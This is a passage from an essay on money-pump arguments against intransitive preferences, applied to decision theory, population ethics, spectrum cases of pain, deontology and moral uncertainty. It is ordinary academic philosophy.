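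Maurice's preferences form no loop if staying at home when he could have climbed is a different option from staying at home when he could have seen Rome. But Broome objects, much as Gustafsson did to Schick, that if we could always split options like this, any preferences would count as coherent. So there must be cases where a rational person has to treat "C when A was the alternative" and "C when B was the alternative" as equivalent. Levy accepts this, but says that the person may still regard C differently when both A and B are available. He gives no reason why adding a third option should matter when swapping one alternative for another does not. Without one, his reply works for Maurice but is much less convincing for Mr. S., who cares only about rank and salary.

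In *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, the philosopher Adrian Piper (2014) makes the more radical objection that a single choice cannot involve a loop. If Mr. S. chooses once from three jobs, the job he takes is the one he most prefers, and any ranking he produces in that act is transitive. He can have a loop only if he has made conflicting choices on different occasions, and then memory and planning are relevant again.

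Piper acknowledges that this assumes the theory of revealed preference, on which people's choices are the only standard for what they prefer. But if a preference is a lasting disposition, as Davidson and colleagues treat it, Mr. S. can have all three preferences at once without acting on any of them, just as he is disposed to take A over B even while he is asleep.

### Two lotteries over fruit

An argument with only two options avoids Levy's objection because we don't have to guess what someone would prefer out of three. Carlsmith gives one in his essay on ethics without moral truths. His agent prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. She can choose between lottery I, which gives a 50% chance each of apples and pears, and lottery II, which gives a 50% chance each of oranges and grapes.

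She prefers apples to oranges and pears to grapes, so lottery I seems better. But she also prefers grapes to apples and oranges to pears, so lottery II seems better. If she follows both comparisons, she prefers I to II and II to I, which the usual meaning of "prefer" rules out.

Carlsmith derives this from a principle of stochastic dominance, a rule for comparing lotteries by the chances they give. As he first states it, lottery B is better than lottery A if, for every outcome of A, B is at least as likely to give something better as A is to give that outcome. He later added a note that this formulation is not right. Suppose A pays a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100, each equally likely, while B has a 1% chance of paying $101 and otherwise pays nothing. A has a 1% chance of giving each of its outcomes, and B has a 1% chance of beating that outcome. By the first formulation B is better,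 which is absurd, because the same 1% chance is counted once for each of A's 100 outcomes.

The example needs a rule that uses each portion of a lottery only once. Suppose we divide the chances in both lotteries into equal portions and match each portion of one with a different portion of the other. If, under some matching, the agent prefers what the first lottery gives in every pair, she should prefer the first lottery. This rule no longer favors lottery B over A, because B's 1% chance of $101 can beat only one of A's hundred outcomes. But it still favors each fruit lottery over the other, since each has two equal portions and gives the preferred fruit in both pairs under one of the two matchings.

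This rule combines two claims, which a coin toss helps to separate.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery I | Apples | Pears |
| Lottery II | Oranges | Grapes |
| Lottery II, reversed | Grapes | Oranges |

One claim is state-by-state dominance: if the agent prefers one lottery's outcome to the other's however the coin lands, she should prefer that lottery. So she should prefer I to II, and the reversed version of II to I. These preferences contradict each other once we add the claim that only the chances matter, so that two lotteries offering the same chances of the same outcomes are interchangeable in all her preferences. Without this further claim, she may regard the two versions of II as different things. Indifference between them would not be enough for a contradiction, because it would only give her another violation of transitivity, which she already thinks is acceptable.

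A common definition of stochastic dominance does not produce the contradiction. On that definition, one lottery dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome a higher chance. Suppose the agent is indifferent between apples and pears, and between oranges and grapes. Lottery I is then certain to give something at least as good as apples, while II has only a 50% chance of doing so. But II is certain to give something at least as good as oranges, while I has only a 50% chance, so neither lottery dominates the other.

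This definition and the matching rule agree when preferences are transitive, but they can disagree when preferences are circular. In 1978 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn proposed a definition under which dominance is intransitive when the underlying preferences are. *Comparing Probability Measures on a Set with an Intransitive Preference Relation* offers several alternatives under which dominance is transitive even though the preferences are not. The agent can therefore keep some form of stochastic dominance, but she has to reject the matching rule and so one of the two claims it combines.

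Carlsmith expects someone who tries to apply circular preferences to all her decisions to face many conflicts like this, but he leaves open whether the results would make less sense than the circular preferences themselves. He also imagines a carefree agent who replies that she can just pick whichever lottery she wants. She can, but we still wouldn't know which of the two claims she rejects.

### Three tickets with the same chances

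The conflict is starker when three options form a loop. Suppose Mr. S. will get a job by rolling a fair die and can choose one of three tickets.

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | A | B | C |
| Ticket 2 | B | C | A |
| Ticket 3 | C | A | B |

If the die shows 1 or 2, ticket 1 gives him A and ticket 2 gives him B. If it shows 3 or 4, he gets B from ticket 1 and C from ticket 2, and if it shows 5 or 6, he gets C from ticket 1 and A from ticket 2. He prefers what ticket 1 gives in every case, so by state-by-state dominance he should prefer ticket 1 to ticket 2. In the same way, he should prefer ticket 2 to ticket 3, and ticket 3 to ticket 1. Yet each ticket gives a one in three chance of each job, so if only the chances matter, the tickets are all the same lottery and he prefers that lottery to itself.

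Mr. S. could keep state-by-state dominance and deny that only the chances matter. His preferences among the three tickets would then form another loop, with no contradiction. But he would care which numbers on the die go with which jobs, although he has no interest in the numbers and every job is as likely as before. If he held ticket 2, he would pay a small fee to have its jobs rearranged to match ticket 1. Someone who expects to compare the job they get with the one they would have got on the same roll might have a reason to care, but Mr. S., as described, does not.

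### Violations without a strict loop

Transitivity can fail without circular strict preferences. *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012) describes a rock climber who prefers higher peaks but can tell two climbs apart only if their heights differ enough. He is indifferent between Mont Blanc (4,810 metres) and Monte Rosa (4,633 metres), and between Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso (4,061 metres), but he prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso. Transitivity requires him to like Gran Paradiso at least as much as Mont Blanc, and he does not. A dealer cannot simply take him through a cycle of trades among these three peaks, because he has only one strict preference.

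In 2010 Gustafsson used the table of tickets to turn such cases into strict loops. Let A, B and C be Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso. Where ticket 1 gives A, ticket 2 gives B; it also replaces B with C, and C with A. The climber is indifferent about the first two changes and welcomes the third, so he should prefer ticket 2 to ticket 1. Likewise he should prefer ticket 3 to ticket 2, and ticket 1 to ticket 3. These preferences over tickets are circular, so the usual money pumps apply.

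The same table can be used against anyone with complete preferences that violate transitivity. Every such violation involves three options where the agent ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, but strictly prefers C to A. For that agent, one of the two tickets is then better in one event and at least as good in the others. The argument needs a slightly stronger dominance principle than it did for Mr. S., one that counts a ticket as better if it is at least as good in every event and better in an event that has some chance of happening. Gustafsson considers this principle less demanding than the transitivity he uses it to defend.

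Mongin questions whether suitable tickets always exist, though he does not dispute the principle. One problem is that the probabilities have to be the climber's own. If the climber is convinced that the die will never show 1 or 2, he has no reason to prefer ticket 1 to ticket 3, and the strict loop disappears. Mongin calls the remaining preferences well behaved, but they still violate transitivity, because the climber is now indifferent between tickets 1 and 3 while preferring 3 to 2 and 2 to 1.

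Mongin's main objection is that what someone prefers may depend on which event occurs. Suppose the climb each ticket gives depends on how fit the climber is next year. If he is in excellent shape, all three climbs will be equally dull, and if he is in mediocre shape, they will be equally horrendous. He will care which one he gets only if he is in fair shape. He then has a strict preference between just two of the tickets, so there is no loop. Mongin argues that replacing fitness with a three-colour roulette wheel does not help, because the climber is still uncertain about his fitness. The three colours and three levels of fitness make nine possible cases, and the colour alone does not settle what he prefers.

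But in this example the nine cases are enough to restore the loop. In the six where the climber is in excellent or mediocre shape, he is indifferent between the tickets, and in the other three he compares them exactly as he did with the die. As long as each colour might come up in a year when he is in fair shape, each ticket is again at least as good as another in every case and better in one. The objection works better against Mongin's other example, a gambler who is superstitious about the colours themselves. In any case, Mongin concludes only that the argument is valid but that Gustafsson has not shown that it covers every violation.

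### Other choices in place of events

Dougherty's "deluxe" money pump, in which the trader holds one unit of each good, brings back the trades but uses the same kind of reasoning. The trader's other choices take the place of the die. In his example, the goods are pints of vanilla (V), strawberry (S) and chocolate (C) ice cream. The trader likes every swap she is offered: giving vanilla and a fee for strawberry, then strawberry for chocolate, then chocolate for vanilla. Dougherty lists all eight ways she could respond, arranged here by her decision on the first deal.

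| Deals 2 and 3 | If she accepts deal 1 | If she refuses deal 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | 1 V, 1 S, 1 C, minus the fee | 2 V, 0 S, 1 C |
| Accepts only deal 2 | 0 V, 1 S, 2 C, minus the fee | 1 V, 0 S, 2 C |
| Accepts only deal 3 | 1 V, 2 S, 0 C, minus the fee | 2 V, 1 S, 0 C |
| Refuses both | 0 V, 2 S, 1 C, minus the fee | 1 V, 1 S, 1 C |

In every row, accepting gives her one more strawberry and one less vanilla for the fee, and she prefers this to refusing. The other two deals work the same way, so she accepts all three and ends up in the top left of the table, although refusing them all would have left her in the bottom right.

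The table also shows why her decisions must not affect one another. If accepting the first deal would cause her to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should compare top left with bottom right and refuse. To rule this out, Dougherty assumes that her choices do not change her later preferences and that she decides each deal by her preferences alone. A resolute agent who decides by a plan does not fit the second assumption, so the deluxe pump answers the objection from foresight but does not settle the dispute about plans.

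Dougherty regrets that the pump doesn't work on people whose circular preferences disappear when they have more than one pint, because these people seem irrational too. It also doesn't work on Mr. S., who can hold only one job, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's upfront pump does.

### Giving up state-by-state dominance

A defender of circular preferences can instead accept that only the chances matter and reject state-by-state dominance. This requires some other way to compare lotteries, and Fishburn developed one in *Nontransitive Measurable Utility* (1982). Let φ(x, y) measure how strongly the agent prefers x to y, with φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y), so that the number is negative if she prefers y. She prefers lottery P to lottery Q exactly when

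Σ p(x) · q(y) · φ(x, y) > 0

Here p(x) is the chance of x in P, q(y) is the chance of y in Q, and the sum runs over every pair of outcomes. In effect, she compares the lotteries as though each had its own separate draw. For the fruit lotteries, each of the four comparisons has a weight of 1/4. Lottery I wins with apples against oranges and pears against grapes, and loses with apples against grapes and pears against oranges. If all four preferences are equally strong, the sum is zero and she is indifferent. If they are not, she may prefer one lottery to the other, but she can't prefer each to the other. The three job tickets always tie, because their chances are the same.

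So circular preferences need not lead to contradictions in choice under uncertainty. But the rule makes Mr. S. indifferent between ticket 1 and ticket 2, although he knows that he will prefer the job on ticket 1 whatever the die shows. He can answer that the same objection applies to every ticket, since he will also prefer the job on ticket 3 to the one on ticket 1 whatever the die shows. On his view, "better whatever happens" is a good guide only when preferences are not circular.

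He can keep part of dominance by holding that a ticket is worse if it gives the same job in every event with a fee attached, so he can still object to throwing money away. But suppose ticket 1 carries a fee small enough that he would still prefer A⁻ to B, B⁻ to C and C⁻ to A. He prefers ticket 1 without the fee to ticket 1 with it, and ticket 2 offers the same chances as ticket 1 without the fee, so he should choose ticket 2. This is odd, because on every roll of the die ticket 1 would give him a job he prefers to the one from ticket 2, even after paying the fee.

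## How are these arguments used against moral theories?

Mr. S. could drop any one of his preferences without wronging anybody. Moral judgements can form the same kind of loop, but each judgement may seem too important to drop. A well-known case comes from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

### Three worlds

Suppose we can put a number on how well a life goes for the person living it, so that any life above zero is worth living.

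| World | Who exists | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1,000 at 101, and 1,000,000 more at 1 | 1,101,000 | about 1.1 |
| Z | All 1,001,000 at 2 | 2,002,000 | 2 |

A+ seems better than A, because the original thousand are all better off and the million newcomers have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because the same people exist, total and average welfare are both higher, and everyone is equally well off. But A seems better than Z, because A is a small utopia and every life in Z is only just worth living.

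The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a utopia. Carlsmith derives it from transitivity and two other principles. The first, Benign Addition, is that making everyone who exists better off while adding people whose lives are worth living is an improvement. The second, non-anti-egalitarianism, is that if two populations are the same size, the one with higher total welfare, higher average welfare and more equality is better.

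Suppose a planner accepts all three judgements and prefers whichever world is better. Carlsmith imagines such a planner paying to go from A to A+, then to Z, then back to A. She might foresee this and stop on the way, but the Upfront Money Pump works on her even if she plans ahead. Let A⁻ be world A with everyone at 99. The planner starts with A and is offered A⁻, Z and A+, in that order, and accepting any of them ends the offers. At the last offer, she would exchange A for A+. Foreseeing this, she would take Z at the second offer, because she prefers it to A+. She therefore takes A⁻ at the first offer, because she prefers it to Z. A thousand people each lose a point of welfare and nobody gains, although she could have kept A by refusing all three offers.

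The planner can break the loop by dropping one of the judgements, but none is easy to drop. If she rejects Benign Addition, she has to say that making everyone better off and adding some worthwhile lives can fail to be an improvement. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith discusses, leans this way and suggests that creating people whose lives are good but below average is neutral or slightly bad. Awkwardly, a couple deciding whether to have a child might then need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived, since that affects the average. If the planner rejects the second principle, she has to prefer a poorer and more unequal world to a richer and more equal one with the same people. The original thousand do fall from 101 to 2, which may be why Carlsmith says in a follow-up essay that he likes this principle less than he used to. If she keeps both principles, she has to accept the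 Repugnant Conclusion or give up transitivity.

In the follow-up essay, Carlsmith imagines asking someone about one pair of worlds on Monday, another on Tuesday and the third on Wednesday, and she gives the three judgements above. On Thursday he asks whether she has circular preferences, and she says of course not. Her first three answers are incoherent, but they can all accurately describe her preferences. The fourth contradicts them, because anyone with those three preferences has circular preferences.

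If the original thousand stay at 100 in A+, many people are inclined to say that A+ is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as A, which avoids the loop. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, notes that this view still violates transitivity, since A is better than Z and Z is better than A+. But he cites a result by Bossert and Suzumura that implies preferences like these, which don't form a loop, are safe from money pumps. Gustafsson would disagree, because he thinks preferential gaps are exploitable too.

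### From torture to mosquito bites

A loop can also arise within a single life. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) reports asking thousands of people two questions. He first asks whether it would be better to suffer a given pain for a given time, or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. Over 95% choose the shorter pain. He then asks them to compare two very long lives, one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture that the victim later forgets, and the other with sixteen bites a month and no torture. Over 95% say the life with the extra monthly bite is better, however long the two lives last.

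These answers conflict because we can get from the torture to the extra bite by small steps. Stuart Rachels was the first to construct such a chain. Nebel's version starts with a year of agony (A). B is two years of slightly milder pain, C is four years of pain milder still, and so on to Z, which is 2²⁵ years (about 34 million) of something like a hangnail. Each step doubles the duration, so A seems better than B, B better than C, and so on down to Z. But Z seems better than A. Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes a version by Rachels in which each pain lasts a hundred times as long as the one before, and the last one lasts 10⁵⁰ years.

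A hangnail that lasts for 34 million years is hard to judge. Temkin says that similar chains can use many people living at the same time instead of one very long life, so unfamiliar lifespans cannot be the whole explanation.

Rachels (1998) concluded that "better than" is not transitive, though he granted that transitivity has great appeal. He reports three kinds of principle that Temkin thinks threaten it. Some make different factors relevant to different comparisons, some apply only to certain cases, and some allow differences of degree to add up to a difference in kind. All three could apply to the chain from torture to a hangnail. Duration seems to decide comparisons between neighbours in the chain, but it hardly seems to matter when torture is compared with a hangnail.

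Temkin once drew the same conclusion as Rachels but now calls it "too strong". He thinks three claims cannot all be true: that "better than" is transitive, that a slightly milder pain is worse if it lasts much longer, and that no amount of very mild pain is worse than a long period of torture. He compares himself to a juggler who must let one of several precious balls fall but lunges to save each one as it drops.

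He also points out that much everyday reasoning depends on transitivity. Someone choosing among seven cars might compare two, discard the worse one, compare the winner with the next, and finish after six comparisons. This is sensible only if a discarded car can't be better than a car that beats the one it lost to. If the comparisons can form a loop, their order may decide which car she buys.

### In defence of "better than"

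The philosopher John Broome thinks that transitivity is part of the logic of comparatives. On this view, saying that A is better than B, B than C, and C than A is the same sort of mistake as saying this about "taller than". According to Nebel, Temkin replies that there may be a sense of "better than" that is transitive as a matter of language, but there is also an important normative relation, whatever we call it, that need not be transitive. This reply seems fair as far as it goes, because if the audience's comparisons are right, calling them something else will not help anyone decide which pain to choose.

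Michael Huemer agrees with Broome that transitivity follows from what "better" means, but he also has an argument that relies less on the word. He imagines a chain of a hundred pains, starting with torture, in which each pain is twice as long as the last and slightly milder. He then compares suffering all the odd-numbered pains with suffering all the even-numbered ones. The even-numbered pains seem worse, because pain 2 is worse than pain 1, pain 4 is worse than pain 3, and so on. But the odd-numbered pains also seem worse, because pain 3 is worse than pain 2, pain 5 is worse than pain 4, and so on up to pain 99, and pain 1 is worse than pain 100.

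This is the argument about the fruit lotteries again, except that the victim suffers every pain in the collection instead of facing a chance of each, so it doesn't need the claim that only the chances matter. Anyone who rejects it has to deny that making every part of a collection worse makes the whole collection worse. That denial might be plausible if one person suffers all the pains, because they may affect each other. It is much less plausible if a hundred people suffer one pain each.

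Huemer and others also try to explain why the judgements seem compelling. Huemer thinks we often judge how bad something is by how strongly we recoil from it, and that this feeling does not grow in proportion to very large numbers. Nobody feels a thousand times more horror at a billion years of discomfort than at a million. If so, we should distrust the judgement that torture is worse than any amount of discomfort. In *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample to the acyclicity of "better than"*, Alex Voorhoeve instead appeals to a rule of thumb based on similarity. When two pains are almost equally intense, people may ignore the difference and choose by duration. This casts doubt on the comparisons between neighbours. The two explanations locate the mistake in different judgements, so they don't settle which one to give up.

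Nebel's argument is harder to escape. Suppose every life in his chain also contains three years of ecstasy, just enough to make life A, with its year of agony, neither good nor bad overall. (The number can be changed if three seems wrong.) Each later life is worse than the one before it, according to the comparisons between neighbours, and some of them, such as D with its eight years of near-agony, are surely bad. Anything worse than a bad life is also bad, so every life after D is bad, including Z. But the other judgement is that A is worse than Z, so A must be bad too, which contradicts the assumption that it is neither good nor bad.

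This argument does not assume transitivity, only that something worse than a bad thing is bad. Temkin seems prepared to reject such principles. He imagines a full head of hair that gains many hairs at each step but has them spread slightly less evenly, until it has a large bald spot. The head seems hairier after each step, yet it ends up bald. Temkin suggests that we use different criteria for "hairy" and "hairier than". Nebel sees no reason why the number of hairs should matter to one but not the other.

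Nebel also argues against Temkin using Temkin's own suggestion that y is better than x if one would have most reason to prefer y to x. If something better than a good thing might not be good, then a person might have to want x, prefer y to x, and not want y. Nebel can understand how someone could have circular preferences, but he does not think anyone could have that combination of attitudes. The remaining option is that nothing is good or bad, which he considers absurd because some of the lives contain years of agony.

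Nebel himself tentatively suggests that the chains rely on vagueness. One more dollar never seems to make a person rich, but a billionaire is rich. Likewise, a slight drop in intensity never seems enough to make up for twice the duration, though many slight drops may be. On this view, at least one comparison between adjacent steps in the chain is not true, even if we cannot say which. Nebel is open to the idea that enough mild discomfort would be worse than torture, but he finds it hard to accept.

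### From "better" to "preferred"

None of these defences uses a money pump. A money pump tests preferences, and a claim about which world is better is not a preference. In rock, paper, scissors, each gesture beats one of the others and loses to the third. Someone who paid to swap each gesture for the one that beats it would soon run out of money. This would show that "beats" is a poor guide to what to pay for, but it would not show that rock beats paper.

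Using a money pump against a loop in "better than" requires a premise that connects the two, and Temkin's account supplies one. If A is better than Z, Z better than A+, and A+ better than A, then on his account the planner has most reason to have circular preferences. If money pumps also show that circular preferences are irrational, her reasons require her to be irrational. A defender of transitivity will conclude that "better than" has no such loop.

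Herlitz (2020), in *Non-transitive better than relations and rational choice*, draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if the case for a moral view that implies such a loop is strong enough, we should keep the view and change how we make decisions. He describes several ways to understand rational choice that would allow this. In *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology*, Oscar Horta makes the related point that there are several ways to decide which option in a chain of pains is best overall, and that these are available whether or not one accepts transitivity.

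The planner could follow this advice by choosing once among all three worlds and sticking to her choice. If she picks A, she won't end up with A⁻. But she would then have to refuse A+ at the last offer, even though only A and A+ are left and she thinks A+ is better. So she can't always choose whichever of two options she thinks is better, and it becomes less clear what she means by "better".

### When the alternatives matter

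The planner may have a reason to treat A+ differently when Z is possible. Temkin contrasts the Internal Aspects View, on which the value of an outcome depends only on its own features, with an Essentially Comparative View, on which its value can depend on what we compare it with. Carlsmith's case of the planned child shows why someone might accept an Essentially Comparative View.

The woman in that case seemed to have circular preferences, but Carlsmith replied that having a moderately happy child is a different outcome if she has neglected an obligation to pay for the operation. Her full ranking, from best to worst, is then:

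1. A moderately happy child, when no operation is possible
2. No child
3. A very happy child and an expensive operation
4. A moderately happy child whose mother refused the operation

She traded in a circle only because she was wrong about the operation and then about the pregnancy, so her preferences don't form a loop. Had she known the facts, she would have stayed childless without paying anything.

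The population case has the same structure. A+ corresponds to the moderately happy child, A to having no child, and Z to the operation. The planner can say that A+ is better than A if nobody can distribute welfare more equally, but that it is wrong to create a million poor people and then refuse to help them when help is possible. So A+ without the possibility of Z ranks above A, A ranks above Z, and Z ranks above A+ with Z refused.

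This protects her from the Upfront Money Pump only if options she has turned down still count. By the last offer, she has turned Z down and can no longer have it. If only open options count, A+ is now the innocent version, so she would take it, and the rest of the reasoning leads her to accept A⁻ as before. If her earlier chance to have Z still counts against A+, she keeps A and pays nothing.

Gustafsson replied to Schick that outcomes may differ in this way only if it is rational to care about the difference. Mr. S. had trouble explaining why he should care that he once could have had contract A. The mother has a much better explanation, since most people think it matters whether a parent refused treatment for a child, even after the chance has gone. Carlsmith's imaginary opponent worries that this kind of reply can rescue any position. It need not do so if it relies on a difference that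 people cared about before anyone mentioned money pumps.

But the planner has to accept that two versions of A+ can differ in value even though everyone leads exactly the same life in both. She can't accept this if she thinks that only people's welfare matters to how good a world is. Even if she accepts it, she may not need to reject transitivity. She ranks A+ above A when those are the only two worlds, and she ranks A first, Z second and A+ last when all three are included. Both rankings are transitive. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, likewise argues that the Essentially Comparative View gives very limited support for intransitivity.

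### Two wrong acts that help everyone

Many moral theories are mainly about which acts are permissible, and only partly about which outcomes are better. According to deontological theories, it is wrong to harm people in certain ways even if this does more good than harm. Consequentialist theories judge acts by their results alone. Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, argues against a modest deontological principle, which forbids harming one person in certain ways to give others a greater but comparable benefit. The principle leaves open whether an enormous benefit could justify such harms.

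In Huemer's example, a prison worker called Mary finds two prisoners strapped to machines that torture them with electricity. She can't switch the machines off, but she can turn two dials. The first dial increases the first prisoner's pain by one unit and reduces the second's by two. The other dial increases the second prisoner's pain by one unit and reduces the first's by two.

| | First prisoner's pain | Second prisoner's pain |
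|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 3 |
| After turning one dial | 4 | 1 |
| After turning both | 2 | 2 |

The principle forbids Mary to turn the first dial, because that would mean torturing one innocent person more to help another. It forbids her to turn the second for the same reason, whether or not she has turned the first. But if she turns both, each prisoner suffers less and nobody suffers more. If a single dial had done all of this, turning it would surely have been right.

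Huemer makes the conflict precise with two principles. One is that whether behaviour is permissible cannot depend on whether we count it as one action or two. The other is that a pair of acts is wrong if the first is wrong and the second is also wrong for someone who does the first. The condition on the second act allows for cases such as a bomb disposal expert who must cut two wires at once. Cutting either wire alone would be wrong, but once he is cutting one, he ought to cut the other. On the deontologist's view, Mary's second act is wrong even given the first, so she may not turn both dials.

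This is not a money pump, because nobody takes anything from Mary if she leaves the dials alone. In both arguments, though, someone makes each decision by a rule that looks right and ends up with a result that is worse for everyone than another she could have had. The blog post *The biggest problem with deontology* gives a version with money, in which one computer program steals a dollar from A to give B two dollars, and another steals a dollar from B to give A two dollars.

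A deontologist might say that the prisoners would consent. But Huemer imagines that each consents only to the dial that helps him, so neither has consented to the increase in his own pain. Both would still rather have Mary turn both dials than neither, much as someone facing a mugger may prefer a punch to a bullet without agreeing to either. A deontologist might also say that the second turn compensates the first prisoner for what Mary did to him. Huemer answers that one may not compensate a victim by harming another innocent person, just as a thief may not rob one person to repay another.

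Huemer considers it ad hoc to say that the two acts are permissible because together they help everyone, though this is perhaps the natural response. He asks us to suppose that Mary turns one dial, quits her job, and ten years later meets the same two prisoners in another prison, where she turns the other dial. He expects deontologists to condemn both acts, and he sees no reason why the verdict should change if the acts are one second apart.

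But the two cases also differ in what Mary intends. If she turns both dials in quick succession, she presumably means to help both prisoners, whereas if she waits ten years, she had no plan to help the first prisoner when she increased his pain. Huemer removes this difference by supposing that she would have turned either dial without the other, perhaps because she is a consequentialist. A deontologist who judges acts partly by the plan they belong to can say that Mary then acts wrongly, even though the result is good, but that she would not act wrongly if she had planned to turn both dials to help both prisoners.

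That reply would not cover a newer variant in the post *Should Deontologists Assist With Wrongdoing?*, where two different people control the two reductions in pain. Neither has to know what the other intends. If both respect the prohibition, both victims stay at level 3, and if both violate it, both victims go down to level 2. The post describes Huemer as a deontologist himself who has no good solution to his own paradox. In the 2009 paper he calls consequentialism the only natural way out, and admits that he can do little to make its other implications less disturbing, such as that a doctor may kill one healthy patient for organs that would save five. (Absolute prohibitions can produce the opposite puzzle, as Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out: two acts may each be permissible although doing both is not.)

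### Starting to push

Appealing to plans creates a separate problem when the agent expects to learn something. Suppose three people are inside suitcases, one on a footbridge and two on the track below, in the path of a trolley. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would kill the person in it and save the other two. Nobody knows who is in which suitcase, so pushing raises each person's chance of survival from one in three to two in three. Some deontologists would permit the push because it is in everyone's interest, given what anyone knows. They would forbid it once they knew who was in the suitcase on the bridge, since it would no longer be in that person's interest.

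Now suppose that pushing takes a while and the pusher will learn who is where before she finishes. She starts, because pushing is then good for everyone in expectation, but stops when she finds out who is in the top suitcase. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* adds that being pushed partway leaves that person mildly traumatized. This is very close to a money pump, because the result is the same as if she had done nothing, except that one person is worse off.

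If she foresees this, she won't start. Nobody is traumatized, but the two people on the track die, and everyone's chance of survival stays at one in three instead of rising to two in three. She could instead resolve at the start to keep pushing whatever she learns. The post objects that this undermines the intuitions that made deontology attractive. It may once have been in everyone's interest for her to later throw one bystander under a trolley to save two others, because nobody knew who the bystander would be. If such past interests can justify killing, it is no longer clear when killing one to save two is forbidden.

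A deontologist can answer that a plan counts only if the agent has actually made it, or only if the people affected have agreed to it. Either limit would protect most bystanders. But whether the pusher may kill someone could then depend on what she decided before she knew who it would be, and some people will find this no easier to accept than Huemer's paradox.

### Following one's favourite theory

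Most people are not certain that any one moral theory is true. A simple policy is to follow whichever theory one finds most credible, which critics have named My Favourite Theory. In 2014 Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended this policy, partly on the ground that it is immune to money pumps. Following the favourite theory won't produce a loop unless the theory itself does. A rival policy is to choose the option most likely to be right, adding up one's credence in every theory that favours it. This can produce a loop, as majority voting can. Someone who divides her credence equally among three theories may find that two of them rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A.

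Gustafsson later changed his mind. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), he argues that the policy can require a plan that is worse, in expectation, according to every theory the person takes seriously. Suppose someone divides her credence equally between theories T₁ and T₂. A new paper contains a strong argument for one of them. She doesn't yet know which, but reading the paper will raise her credence in that theory to 60%. She will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 according to both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 according to the theory the paper supports and 1 according to the other.

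Whichever theory she comes to favour, the risky option will be better by its standards, worth 5 rather than 4. Before she reads the paper, however, a plan to always take the risky option is worse by both theories' standards than always taking the safe one. If T₁ is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper supports T₁ and a 40% chance that it supports T₂, so the risky plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 by T₁'s standards and, by symmetry, by T₂'s. The safe plan is worth 4 by either. More generally, if reading the paper raises her credence in one theory by ε, the risky plan is worth 3 + 4ε, which is less than 4 whenever ε is below 1/4.

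The plan is bad because, on each theory, it gains only one unit of value when that theory guides the choice and loses three when the other does. Always taking the safe option would be better on both theories. This conclusion doesn't assume that a unit of value on T₁ is worth the same as a unit on T₂, since we only compare values within each theory.

The risky option changes depending on what the paper says, which may seem strange, but Gustafsson reaches the same result with a more complicated example that lacks this feature. The problem also affects several other policies that avoid comparing units of value between theories, such as scoring each option by how many others it beats on each theory, or rescaling each theory's values so that the gap between the best and worst available options is always the same.

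A resolute person could decide in advance to take the safe option and stick to it. Gustafsson objects that she would have to ignore moral evidence she receives later, and that there is no reason to give special authority to the moment when she made the plan. The first objection seems a little unfair, since she knew she would receive such evidence and allowed for it in her plan. The second is his usual objection to resolute choice, and those who rejected it in the case of Mr. S. can reject it here.

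The alternative is to maximize expected moral value, weighting each theory's values by its credibility. This avoids the bad plan, but it requires an exchange rate between theories, and Gustafsson thinks any such rate is arbitrary. A universal scale of moral value would not help much. Two versions of utilitarianism could agree about every choice while one assigns twice as much value to everything, and no argument for utilitarianism supports one version over the other. He tentatively concludes that an arbitrary rate may still be the best we can do, if we keep to the same one throughout. He also mentions that it may be irrational to be uncertain about morality at all. That would remove the problem, but we would still not know which theory to be certain of.

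## Must all values be comparable?

Someone who divides her credence between moral theories may have no exchange rate between their units of value. She can have the same problem with two values she doesn't doubt. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) describes Patricia, who could become an artist, with creative freedom and no boss, or a banker, with financial security and regular trips abroad. She can imagine both lives in as much detail as she likes and still rank neither above the other, and raising the artist's salary by $1,000 would not settle it. A planner might be in the same position with two policies, one better for people's liberty and the other for their welfare.

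Let A be the artist's life, B the banker's, and A⁺ the artist's life with the extra $1,000. If Patricia were indifferent between A and B, the money would make her prefer A⁺ to B. It does not, so she seems to have a preferential gap between A and B, written A ∥ B.

This insensitivity to small changes gives the distinction practical content. Gustafsson asks us to take a person who obeys expected utility theory and relabel all her indifferences as gaps. She now formally violates completeness, but she is no easier to exploit. He therefore treats insensitivity to some small loss as part of what a gap is. He also assumes that if Patricia is still perplexed when A is made slightly worse, she should also be perplexed when B is made worse by some small amount.

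A range of exchange rates produces gaps of this kind. Suppose the planner gives welfare a weight somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7 and gives liberty the rest. She ranks one policy at least as high as another only if it scores at least as well on every weight in that range. A policy with only 10 points of welfare scores between 3 and 7. A policy with only 10 points of liberty has the same range, but it scores 7 when the welfare policy scores 3, and 3 when the welfare policy scores 7, so she cannot rank them. Adding a point of welfare to the first policy doesn't change this, because at a welfare weight of 0.3 it still scores only 3.3 against the liberty policy's 7. With 24 points of welfare it would win on every weight, so the planner can still rank such policies when the difference is large enough.

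### What the test proves

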